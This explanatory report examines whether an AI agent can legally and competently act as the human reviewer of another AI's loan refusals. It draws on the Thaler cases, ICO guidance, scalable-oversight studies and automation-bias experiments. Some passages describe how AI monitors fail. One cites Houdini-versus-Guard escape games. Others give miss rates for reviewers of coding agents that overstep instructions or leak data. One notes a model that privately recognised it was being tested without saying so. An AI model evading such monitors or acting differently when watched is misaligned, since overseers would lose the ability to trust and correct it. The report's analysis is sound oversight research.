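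In *Thaler v. Vidal*, the US patent office had refused two applications because "a machine does not qualify as an inventor", according to Justia's *Thaler v. Vidal, No. 21-2347 (Fed. Cir. 2022)* (2022). The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, agreed in August 2022. The Patent Act calls inventors "individuals" but doesn't define the word. According to Holland & Knight (2022), the court relied on an earlier Supreme Court decision that "individual", as a noun, ordinarily means a human being, and it found support in dictionaries. That meaning applies unless there is some sign that Congress intended another, and the court found none, as Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries August 10, 2022* (2022) reports. The court also rejected Thaler's argument based on the word "whoever" elsewhere in the act, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Stephen Thaler v. Vidal/USPTO* (2022). The Supreme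 Court declined to hear his appeal in 2023.

This is the closest match for Colorado, whose act also uses the noun "individual" without defining it. A Colorado court wouldn't have to follow a federal court's reading of a federal patent law, but it would probably start from the same ordinary meaning. To overcome that meaning, the lender would need some sign that Colorado's lawmakers meant to include software, and the act's references to human analysis suggest the opposite.

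The UK's patent act defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, not as an "individual". This gave Thaler more room to argue that DABUS was the inventor because it had done the devising. In December 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that the act's structure and content could only be read to mean that the inventor is a natural person. It said DABUS was "not a person at all, let alone a natural person". The act lets other persons, including companies, obtain a patent in some circumstances, but they have to claim through the inventor. It also requires applicants to identify the "person or persons" whom they believe to be the inventor.

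Thaler lost even though the court accepted, for the purposes of the case, that DABUS had created the technical advances on its own. Nobody had investigated whether that was true. The lender's lawyer faces the same difficulty, because proof that B reviews files very well would not make B a human reviewer.

The judges said that whether the law should let machines be inventors was a separate policy question, which they did not decide. Similarly, someone who thinks B would serve applicants better than a tired officer may have a good argument for amending the review rules and still be wrong about what they now require. The court also remarked that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool. At the lender, the equivalent would be an officer who decides each case with B's help.

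In the copyright case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register the picture. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) says the Copyright Office drew on the Copyright Act's provisions on duration, transfer and inheritance to interpret the act's word "author". An ordinary US copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, a period that nobody can calculate for a program. Thaler also invoked the rule that makes an employer the author of an employee's work. According to Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the court answered that this rule presupposes a valid copyright, which a non-human author can't create.

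On 2 March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, without comment, as Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026) reports. Hicks Johnson's *The Supreme Court Declines to Answer AI's Authorship Question* points out that the refusal was not a ruling on the merits. Knobbe Martens therefore overstates its legal effect in describing it as essentially applying the human-author rule nationwide. The appeals court's decision stands, and the Supreme Court could still take up the question in a later case.

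B's textual argument is weaker than Thaler's was. The judges in Thaler's cases had to infer that "inventor" and "author" meant human beings, whereas the California and UK tests include the word "human". A court that refused to treat a machine as an "author" therefore has little reason to accept one as a "human reviewer".

The reasoning about ownership applies less well to review laws. Patents and copyrights are property, and part of the difficulty in both fields was that a machine can't own property or pass it on. A reviewer doesn't need to own anything, and nothing in the review rules depends on the reviewer's lifespan, as a copyright's term can depend on the author's. Colorado does require the reviewer to be "trained", but that word can also describe software, in a different sense. If a review law said only "reviewer", the Thaler cases would give a court much less reason to insist on a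 person.

The courts also left open how much a person must contribute, because Thaler had named the machine as the sole creator. Knobbe Martens lists this among the questions the copyright case leaves unresolved.

### What regulators have written about AI supervisors

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether an AI agent can be the human reviewer of another system's decision. The nearest official discussion is in the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*. The regulator expects that organisations may struggle to monitor a growing number of AI agents and may need "supervisor agents" to help. It also suggests a separate monitoring system, possibly another agent, that would interpret the first agent's logs and intervene where necessary.

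That is close to B's job, and the lender could cite it as evidence that the regulator sees value in machine supervision. But the ICO makes these suggestions when discussing accountability and record-keeping. On automated decisions, it reminds organisations that people can ask for a human to intervene, and tells them to consider how humans can do so effectively. It doesn't suggest that a supervisor agent could be that human. It also writes that AI agents "are not and should not be considered as legal entities". Even legal personality wouldn't be enough under the AI Act, since a company has it but isn't a natural person.

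Colorado may address the question sooner. The attorney general's rules on the review right, due by 1 January 2027, could state whether a business may designate software as the reviewer. The act authorises rules that "clarify and implement" its requirements, and a rule excluding software would easily fit that description. But to allow software, the attorney general would have to explain how a program is an "individual", and a court might find that the rule changed the requirement instead of clarifying it.

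## Competence: whether AI reviewers can find another AI's mistakes

Even if the laws didn't require a human reviewer, the lender would still have to show that agent B is competent to review agent A's refusals. The laws describe competence mostly as knowledge of the system and its output. An applicant is more likely to care whether the reviewer notices a mistake in their file.

### Three skills

A reviewer can have any one of these skills without the others:

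- **Knowing the subject.** A loan reviewer has to understand payslips, debts and the lender's criteria.
- **Knowing how the reviewed system fails.** The reviewer might know, for example, that A tends to undercount income that arrives irregularly.
- **Spotting errors in a given case.** The reviewer has to notice that this applicant's bank statements show 3,100 a month where A recorded 1,300.

Knowing the subject is probably the easiest of these for B, since current language models can explain a bank statement and apply a written lending policy.

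B can learn about some of A's weaknesses from the developer's documentation, but only those already found. If A is a language model, researchers may be able to find more by examining its internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one component to translate a model's internal activity into text and another to reconstruct the activity from that text. When Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases where the model had internally identified its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. AI agents with the tool also did better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately made to behave badly.

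The lender may not be able to use such a tool. It requires access to A's internal activity, which a vendor may not provide, and it does not apply if A is a conventional credit-scoring model. B would then have to work from A's outputs and any reasons A gives for them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) warns that this kind of monitoring may catch less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. If A's stated reason for a refusal is "insufficient income" but its calculation depended on something else, B could check the income carefully and still miss the mistake. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

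B may not need to know this much in California. If B knows what a score of 540 means for an application, it could arguably "interpret and use" the score without knowing how A calculated it. But B could not tell from that knowledge which of the day's 1,000 refusals are wrong.

### How AI review works

The simplest method is grading, in which a model receives a question and another model's answer and decides whether the answer is right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), the judges had to do this from their own knowledge, without a reference answer. B would similarly read the file, decide whether the applicant met the criteria, and confirm or reverse the refusal. It could also check each step of A's work, first the income figure, then the debts, then the ratio between them. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports, in its summary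 of earlier research, that training models to solve mathematics problems worked much better with feedback on each step than with feedback on the final answer.

A model can also write a critique and leave the verdict to someone else. OpenAI's CriticGPT did this for code in June 2024. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as built for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical use. The paper's newer reviewer can search a whole codebase and run the code. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms with these abilities than when it saw only the proposed change. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the newer reviewer's comments, which suggests that many of the comments were useful but doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

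In a debate, two models argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides between them. If a bank refuses a loan, one model could argue that a missed payment justifies the refusal, and the other could point to a letter in the file where the bank admits the missed payment was its own error. The judge might never have found the letter alone but can easily see why it matters. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) groups debate with "prover-verifier" methods, which also use competition between models to bring out information that a weaker judge may miss.

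Studies in 2024 by Akbir Khan and colleagues and by Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that interacting with a stronger model can make a judge more accurate. *The Oversight Game* also reports a finding from that year's work that weak models can judge strong ones in some conditions but fail when the gap in ability becomes too large.

A weaker model can also supervise a stronger one by labelling examples for it to learn from. The stronger model ends up outperforming its supervisor, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models and found that the stronger one gained more on tasks where the two differed more. They suggest that the models learn from each other's complementary knowledge. The lender could retrain A on B's labels this way, but that would improve later decisions without checking today's refusals.

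### When the reviewer is weaker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the gap in ability affects oversight. They had language models play games in which an overseer, the "Guard", tries to stop an opponent, the "Houdini". They rated the players with Elo scores, the system that chess uses. If the Guard's score in a game is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

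1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when its score equals Houdini's, and about a 9% chance when its score is 400 points lower. Because these scores apply only to one role in one game, Engels and colleagues also used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, as a measure of its general ability. They then estimated how much a gain in general ability improved a model's performance as Guard or Houdini.

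For an opponent 400 points above the overseer in general ability, they predicted these success rates:

- 51.7% in Debate, where the overseer judges which of two debaters is right;
- 13.5% in Mafia, where villagers try to identify a hidden enemy;
- 10.0% in Backdoor Code, where the overseer looks for a hidden flaw in a program; and
- 9.4% in Wargames, where the overseer tries to keep a fictional AI from escaping.

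The Debate figure is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing at random. In the other games, a random overseer would almost never win, so success rates of around 10% reflect some skill but are still very low. The predictions also assume the best number of oversight steps. In a chain of steps, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to work, so two steps that each succeed 90% of the time both succeed only 81% of the time.

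These figures probably make B's task look harder than it is. The Houdini is trying to win, whereas A isn't trying to get its bad refusals past B. The lender could also choose a reviewer that is more capable than A. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are better evidence of the effect of a capability gap than of what current models can do.

Whether a stronger reviewer would help depends on the task. In Debate, more capable judges did better on three of the four question sets, while more capable debaters had little advantage on any of them. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the model inserting the flaw more than the model looking for it.

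### AI reviewers already in use

Software developers already use AI reviewers that act without a person's approval in each case. Coding agents used to ask the user before deleting files or sending data to another computer. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer modes in which a separate AI system approves or blocks many of these actions instead.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer with two stages. A fast filter flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower stage reasons about the flagged actions before it blocks or allows them. OpenAI's version, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) present in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, uses a second agent to judge actions that would take the first one outside its restricted workspace. The companies' own figures are:

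| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions | 17% | – |
| Anthropic | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic | 10,000 real actions by agents working for its staff | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a study | 11% | – |
| OpenAI | Artificial cases of agents overstepping | 9.7% | – |
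| OpenAI | Real actions that users had approved | – | 0.9% |

The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI calculated its 0.9% figure by treating the user's approval as correct, so a reviewer that blocked an action the user had carelessly approved would be counted as raising a false alarm.

In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the planted commands and the AI reviewer caught 89%. This is strong evidence that an AI reviewer can outperform people at some kinds of review. But the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own at stake. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

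The reviewer may do much worse on deliberately ambiguous cases. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a secondhand account of a stress test that varied factors such as the risk of the task and how much an action could affect. The reviewer missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. Because the account is secondhand, it deserves less weight than the companies' own documentation, but it is a reason not to treat 11% or 17% as a fixed property of the reviewer.

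The types of mistakes may matter more to the lender than the rates. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user's request to "clean up" some code did not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. B could make a similar mistake if it noticed that two income figures conflict but accepted a document that doesn't really explain the difference.

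The lender would also have to choose how readily B reverses a refusal. Anthropic's fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If B had the same rates, the fast filter alone would leave about 7 of the 100 wrong refusals in place and reverse about 77 of the 900 correct ones. Using both stages would leave 17 wrong refusals in place and reverse only about 4 correct ones.

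Trębacz and colleagues offer a formula for a similar choice in code review. They want comments that maximise:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A lender that used this formula would have to decide whose costs to count. A wrongly refused applicant loses a loan, while the lender loses only the profit on it. If the lender reverses a correct refusal, it may lose the whole loan. A lender that counted only its own costs would therefore set B to reverse refusals less often, and more of the 100 wrong refusals would stand.

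### Tasks without an answer key

In these tests, researchers could usually check which answers were right, by looking up the answer to a multiple-choice question or running a program. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that people can easily verify and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Those agents were producing research, not reviewing it, so the result doesn't show how well B would check a loan file. But it is a reason not to assume that B would do as well on loans as it does on code.

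Some parts of a loan review can be checked. If the lender requires an income of 2,500 a month and the payslips show 3,100, an officer can tell that A was wrong to refuse the applicant for low income. Other questions are harder to settle, such as whether a gap in employment shows unreliability or whether a relative's promise to help with repayments should count. Two good officers might disagree about these, and then it isn't clear what would count as a mistake by B.

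Waiting to see who repays doesn't solve the problem, because refused applicants never get a loan to repay. If B reverses some refusals, the lender will learn whether those borrowers repay, but not whether the people whose refusals B confirmed would have repaid. Employers have the same difficulty with rejected candidates.

Researchers often use human ratings in place of an answer key. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions, and labelled 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand. They measured the models' errors against these human ratings, but acknowledged that such ratings are subjective. A disagreement could mean that the model was wrong or that its rating reflected something the rater missed.

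*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested AI judges that grade work against written criteria, which is close to what B would do with a lending policy. Language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge, a "decision model", even when they put more effort into the task. The paper suggests possible causes, including unstated conventions and a tendency to read instructions literally, but its data can't distinguish between them. A lender could have the same problem if its officers average a seasonal worker's income over the year but its written policy doesn't mention this. A and B might then both follow the policy and refuse a loan to a fishing guide who earns nothing in January.

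The lender could build a partial answer key by having experienced officers carefully reread a random sample of refusals without seeing B's verdicts. Rereading 400 files at twenty minutes each would take about 133 hours. About 40 of those refusals would be wrong, and if B had caught 32 of them, its measured success rate would be 80%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. The sample would have to be random because the lender would learn little about unnoticed mistakes if it tested B only on those that applicants had complained about.

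### Shared errors and self-preference

Even an accurate reviewer may be of little use if it errs on the same cases as the system it reviews. Kim and colleagues looked for such shared errors in the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

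More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure. A more accurate model in B's place should therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may be mistakes that A also makes.

When the only options are approval and refusal, two models that both get a case wrong must give the same answer. If one model wrongly refuses an applicant and the reviewing model also gets the case wrong, it will confirm the refusal, and there will be no disagreement to reveal the error. On a multiple-choice question, two models may choose different wrong answers, and their disagreement can prompt someone to look again.

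Kim and colleagues also showed how this distorts grading. When they used one model's answers to grade other models, those less accurate than the judge scored too high, because wrong answers they shared with the judge were marked correct. More accurate models scored too low, because their right answers were marked wrong wherever the judge had made a mistake. A lender that relied on B to measure A's accuracy could therefore get a figure too high or too low.

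Earlier studies found that language models can also show self-preference, which means favouring their own work when they act as judges. Goel and colleagues tested whether judges also favour other models that resemble them, by having 9 judges mark the answers of 39 models. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model's answers correct 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Qwen model had scored only 41% and the Llama model 51%. All 9 judges still favoured similar models after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

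To measure how similar two models are, Goel and colleagues started from an existing formula called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two models "agree" on a case if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they should agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A k of 0 means they share no more errors than chance would predict. Goel and colleagues extended the formula to distinguish between different wrong answers and account for each model's confidence.

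One way to reduce self-preference is to hide A's reasoning from B. Anthropic hides the coding agent's messages from its reviewer so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve its actions. It found that the reviewer was less effective when it was also shown those messages and the results of the agent's actions. The lender could have B decide each case from the application alone before seeing A's score. It couldn't hide the score altogether, because California's test requires the reviewer to analyse the output. B could still independently make the same mistake as A.

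Adding more reviewers also helps less than it might seem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. As a result, the ten judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula for equally correlated judges gives the same result: 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. By that formula, a hundred such judges would be equivalent to only about 4.6 independent ones. If ten copies of B all confirmed a refusal, the lender should be much less confident than if ten independent reviewers had done so.

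### What shared errors do to the 100 wrong refusals

Suppose B catches and reverses 80% of the 100 wrong refusals, so 20 remain. Now suppose A and B share a weakness, such as misjudging seasonal income, that causes 50 of the 100. B misses all 50 and catches 80% of the other 50, which is 40, so 60 wrong refusals remain.

B may also reverse refusals that were correct. If it does this to 5% of the 900 correct refusals, it adds 45 mistakes.

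| | No shared blind spot | Shared blind spot on 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals that B reverses | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 20 | 60 |
| Correct refusals that B reverses | 45 | 45 |
| Total mistakes after review | 65 | 105 |
| Share of B's reversals that are right | 64% | 47% |

Without B, there are 100 mistakes. With the shared blind spot, there are 105 after B's review, and more than half of B's reversals are wrong. Whether that is worse than no review depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. B helps 40 people who should have received loans, but wrongly approves 45 others. Those 45 may be glad of the money, but some may struggle to repay it, and the lender bears part of the risk.

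Error consistency (k) is about 0.18 without the blind spot and 0.54 with it. The lender couldn't see this difference from B's accuracy alone. B decides correctly on 93.5% of the refusals without the blind spot and 89.5% with it, a drop that sounds modest even though the blind spot leaves three times as many wrong refusals in place.

Adding a third system, C, with the same abilities as B would help much more if its errors were independent. C would then catch 16 of the 20 wrong refusals that B had missed, leaving 4. If the systems shared the blind spot, B would have missed 60 and C would catch only 8 of them, leaving 52. Adding more reviewers with that blind spot could not bring the number below 50. In either case, C would also reverse about 43 more correct refusals.

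### Using a different model family

The lender could try to avoid shared errors by choosing B from a different company, with a different architecture. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this would help somewhat. Among their 349 models, a typical pair with different developers and architectures chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time when both were wrong, which is still about three times what chance would produce. Having the same developer added about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture added about 8.

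Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Using a model from a different company made even less difference on résumés. The errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, and the correlation was not clearly different for models from the same company. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since one odd rating would make every model look wrong in the same direction. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also found shared errors between different kinds of AI judge, and these persisted when the researchers switched to each vendor's more advanced model. So even if A is a conventional scoring system and B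 is a language model, the lender can't assume that they will make different mistakes.

Shared errors can also affect the same person at several firms. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of these exclusions may have been correct, because the applicants were poor matches for the job. But an applicant wrongly rejected by one firm's AI may be less likely to get an interview at another.

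Some mistakes come from the information that A and B receive, so changing the model would not fix them. If the lender's software copies an income of 3,100 into the file as 1,300, any company's reviewer will confirm the refusal if it reads only that field. The lender would do better to give B the original payslip, much as OpenAI improved its code reviewer by giving it the whole codebase. B might then catch the mistake even if it uses the same model as A.

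## Analysis: whether human reviewers examine what the machine tells them

California's test is whether the loan officer analysed the file, regardless of whether the officer was right. When critics question agent B's accuracy, the lender's lawyer can answer that loan officers miss mistakes too. Experiments with recruiters, bankers and doctors largely support that answer, but it doesn't address California's test.

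### What separates analysis from rubber-stamping

To analyse a refusal, an officer must look at evidence beyond A's output and be ready to disagree with that output. An officer who sees only A's score has no basis for overruling it, and one who reads every payslip but assumes there was a good reason for the refusal isn't testing it.

In one ICO example, a recruiter with access to candidates' CVs reviews every candidate's score, profile and interview responses, and weighs the tool's recommendations before deciding. The regulator counts this as meaningful involvement.

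The lender can easily record which documents an officer opened, but it is harder to know whether the officer would have disagreed if A had been wrong. Researchers can test this by giving people deliberately wrong or biased recommendations.

### Automation bias

People who work with a generally reliable machine tend to check it less. Checking takes effort, accepting takes almost none, and the effort usually turns up nothing. The resulting automation bias leads to two kinds of error:

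- **Omission:** the person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. If A mixes up two applicants' debts and raises no alert, an officer who waits for alerts will miss the mix-up.
- **Commission:** the person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. An officer does this by confirming a refusal for low income when the payslips in the file show enough income.

Psychologists drew this distinction in the 1990s while studying flight crews. In simulators, pilots missed failures that the automated system hadn't reported, and shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning. But pilots' responses to cockpit alarms are a poor guide to how a loan officer will treat a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, confident text makes the bias more likely, though none of the studies it identified tested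 this directly.

The same review describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
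|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right after a wrong suggestion. The gap between the columns somewhat overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it also includes the benefit of correct ones.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below baseline, while right advice greatly improved it. The review adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. An officer can compare A's income figure with a payslip in a minute, but can't easily recalculate a score that combines hundreds of variables. Officers may therefore defer most when A's reasoning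 is hardest to check.

### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States screen résumés for 16 jobs. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four were about equally qualified, two white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded the round if a participant chose that candidate. Participants worked alone in the first round, then saw simulated AI recommendations with no bias, moderate bias or severe bias.

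Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the AI recommended only the white candidates for high-status jobs, about 90% of participants' selections had a white majority, compared with about 9% when it recommended only the non-white candidates. Under moderate bias, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's.

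Participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white ones. So an officer's low opinion of A is weak evidence that the officer reviews its refusals independently.

The participants were members of the public, not recruiters, and they never had to choose a worse candidate to follow the AI. A loan officer who finds a payslip that contradicts A has a reason to disagree that the participants lacked. Each participant also saw only three sets of recommendations, which gave them little chance to notice a racial pattern. A loan officer who reads files one at a time could have the same difficulty when every refusal looks defensible on its own.

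*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mainly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre) studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and their pay depended on their choices. The bankers' applicants were real people who had earlier received money and decided how much to repay, and the recruiters' applicants had added up numbers against the clock.

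About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

Despite that warning, the professionals were no less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women, but with the generic AI they discriminated against them. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The European Commission's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

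Yet the professionals didn't follow either AI closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias. Despite this aversion, the generic AI's bias still affected who was chosen.

Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. They were willing to disagree with it, but they weren't picking out its mistakes. A lender that counted reversals in a group like this would find many and might wrongly take them as proof of careful analysis.

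The two experiments differed in too many ways to show why one group copied the AI and the other often ignored it. The professionals had money at stake and saw an explanation of each grade, while the American participants worked under a short time limit. But in both experiments, biased recommendations shifted human decisions in the direction of the bias.

### Doctors with faulty advice

In a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, researchers gave 44 physicians six fictitious cases and let them consult ChatGPT if they wished. All had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for the other group. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the faulty advice scored significantly lower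 on diagnostic reasoning.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the paper on the trial, suggests that trained doctors remain vulnerable to automation bias even when they are free to ignore the tool. Loan officers have less freedom, since a reviewer in California can't choose to ignore A's output.

Expertise may limit how much people gain from AI as well as how much it misleads them. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggested diagnoses significantly improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the gains, and having the model reason at greater length did not fix the problem.

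An earlier trial is stronger evidence for the lawyer than a list of human failings. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians, some of whom could use a language model along with their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In that test, adding a physician to the model seems to have lost most of the model's advantage.

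Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis of more than a hundred experiments. According to the summary in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), combinations of humans and AI performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining the two also reduced performance where the AI was better than the human and improved it otherwise.

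People may still decide better with AI than without it. If an officer alone decides 80% of cases correctly, A alone decides 90%, and the two together decide 86%, the combination is worse than A but better than the officer. But the result suggests that a lender can't assume an officer will improve A's decisions just by having the final say.

Later research has increasingly separated the effects of right and wrong advice, as the Pakistani trial did, and tested AI in more realistic work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* examined spoken suggestions given to doctors while they were still questioning the patient, and again found signs of overreliance. In Anthropic's 2026 study, paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands planted for them.

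### Employers who called it decision support

The UK regulator, the ICO, found that in actual hiring, tools described as decision support were often making the decisions. For its *Recruitment rewired*, more than 30 employers described their use of automated tools between March 2025 and January 2026. They generally believed they had meaningful human involvement because a hiring manager looked at the scores and selected the candidates.

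Managers focused on candidates with high scores, and the ICO often saw evidence that they were unlikely to review the scores or answers of candidates with low ones. In the ICO's case study, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated, even though a human made the final click.

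So one hiring round can include both meaningful review and rubber-stamping, and the people who most need a second look are the least likely to get one. A lender would have the same problem if its officers carefully checked the loans A recommended approving, where the lender could lose money, but skimmed the refusals.

The employers had a practical reason for this. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. One person spending five minutes on each application would need more than 800 hours, or about 21 working weeks. The regulator found that the tension between efficiency and human involvement was most noticeable when employers rejected people.

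Organisations' own reports are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey of organisations that use AI in which 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. The two sets of findings aren't strictly comparable, since the survey covered many uses of AI besides hiring. But they could both be accurate, because a manager who only glances at a red label could honestly report having checked it.

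The recruitment findings have limits too. The employers took part voluntarily, and the regulator did not audit them. It looked at their processes rather than what happened to candidates. The report shows that human review was often missing where employers thought they had it, but it does not show how many good candidates they lost.

### What partial review does to the 100 wrong refusals

Suppose a loan officer who reads a file properly catches a wrong refusal 80% of the time. If the lender's officers read all 1,000 refusals this way, they catch 80 of the 100 mistakes. If they examine only 40% of the files, chosen at random, they catch 32:

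100 wrong refusals × 0.40 examined × 0.80 caught = 32

Of the 68 remaining wrong refusals, 60 are in files that nobody examined and 8 are in files where an officer missed the mistake. Better training could help officers catch the 8, but only more reading time or a better choice of which files to examine would help them catch the 60.

The result changes with the number of files, how officers choose them, and how far they defer to A:

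| Files examined properly | Mistakes caught in those files | Wrong refusals caught | Officers needed at 20 minutes per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 80% | 80 | 42 |
| 400 at random | 80% | 32 | 17 |
| 400 at random, with officers deferring to A | 30% | 12 | 17 |
| 400 near the cut-off, containing 70 of the mistakes | 80% | 56 | 17 |
| 120 at random | 80% | About 10 | 5 |

The last row shows what the lender's five officers could do in a day. Although a shared blind spot limited B to catching 40 of the 100 mistakes, B would still do better than those five officers, and better than 17 officers who chose files at random.

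If the lender chooses only files near the cut-off for review, the other 600 refusals remain automated under the California and UK tests. The lender also couldn't tell applicants in advance which group they would be in, so it would probably have to prepare the required notices and safeguards for everyone.

### Green's critique and the replies to it

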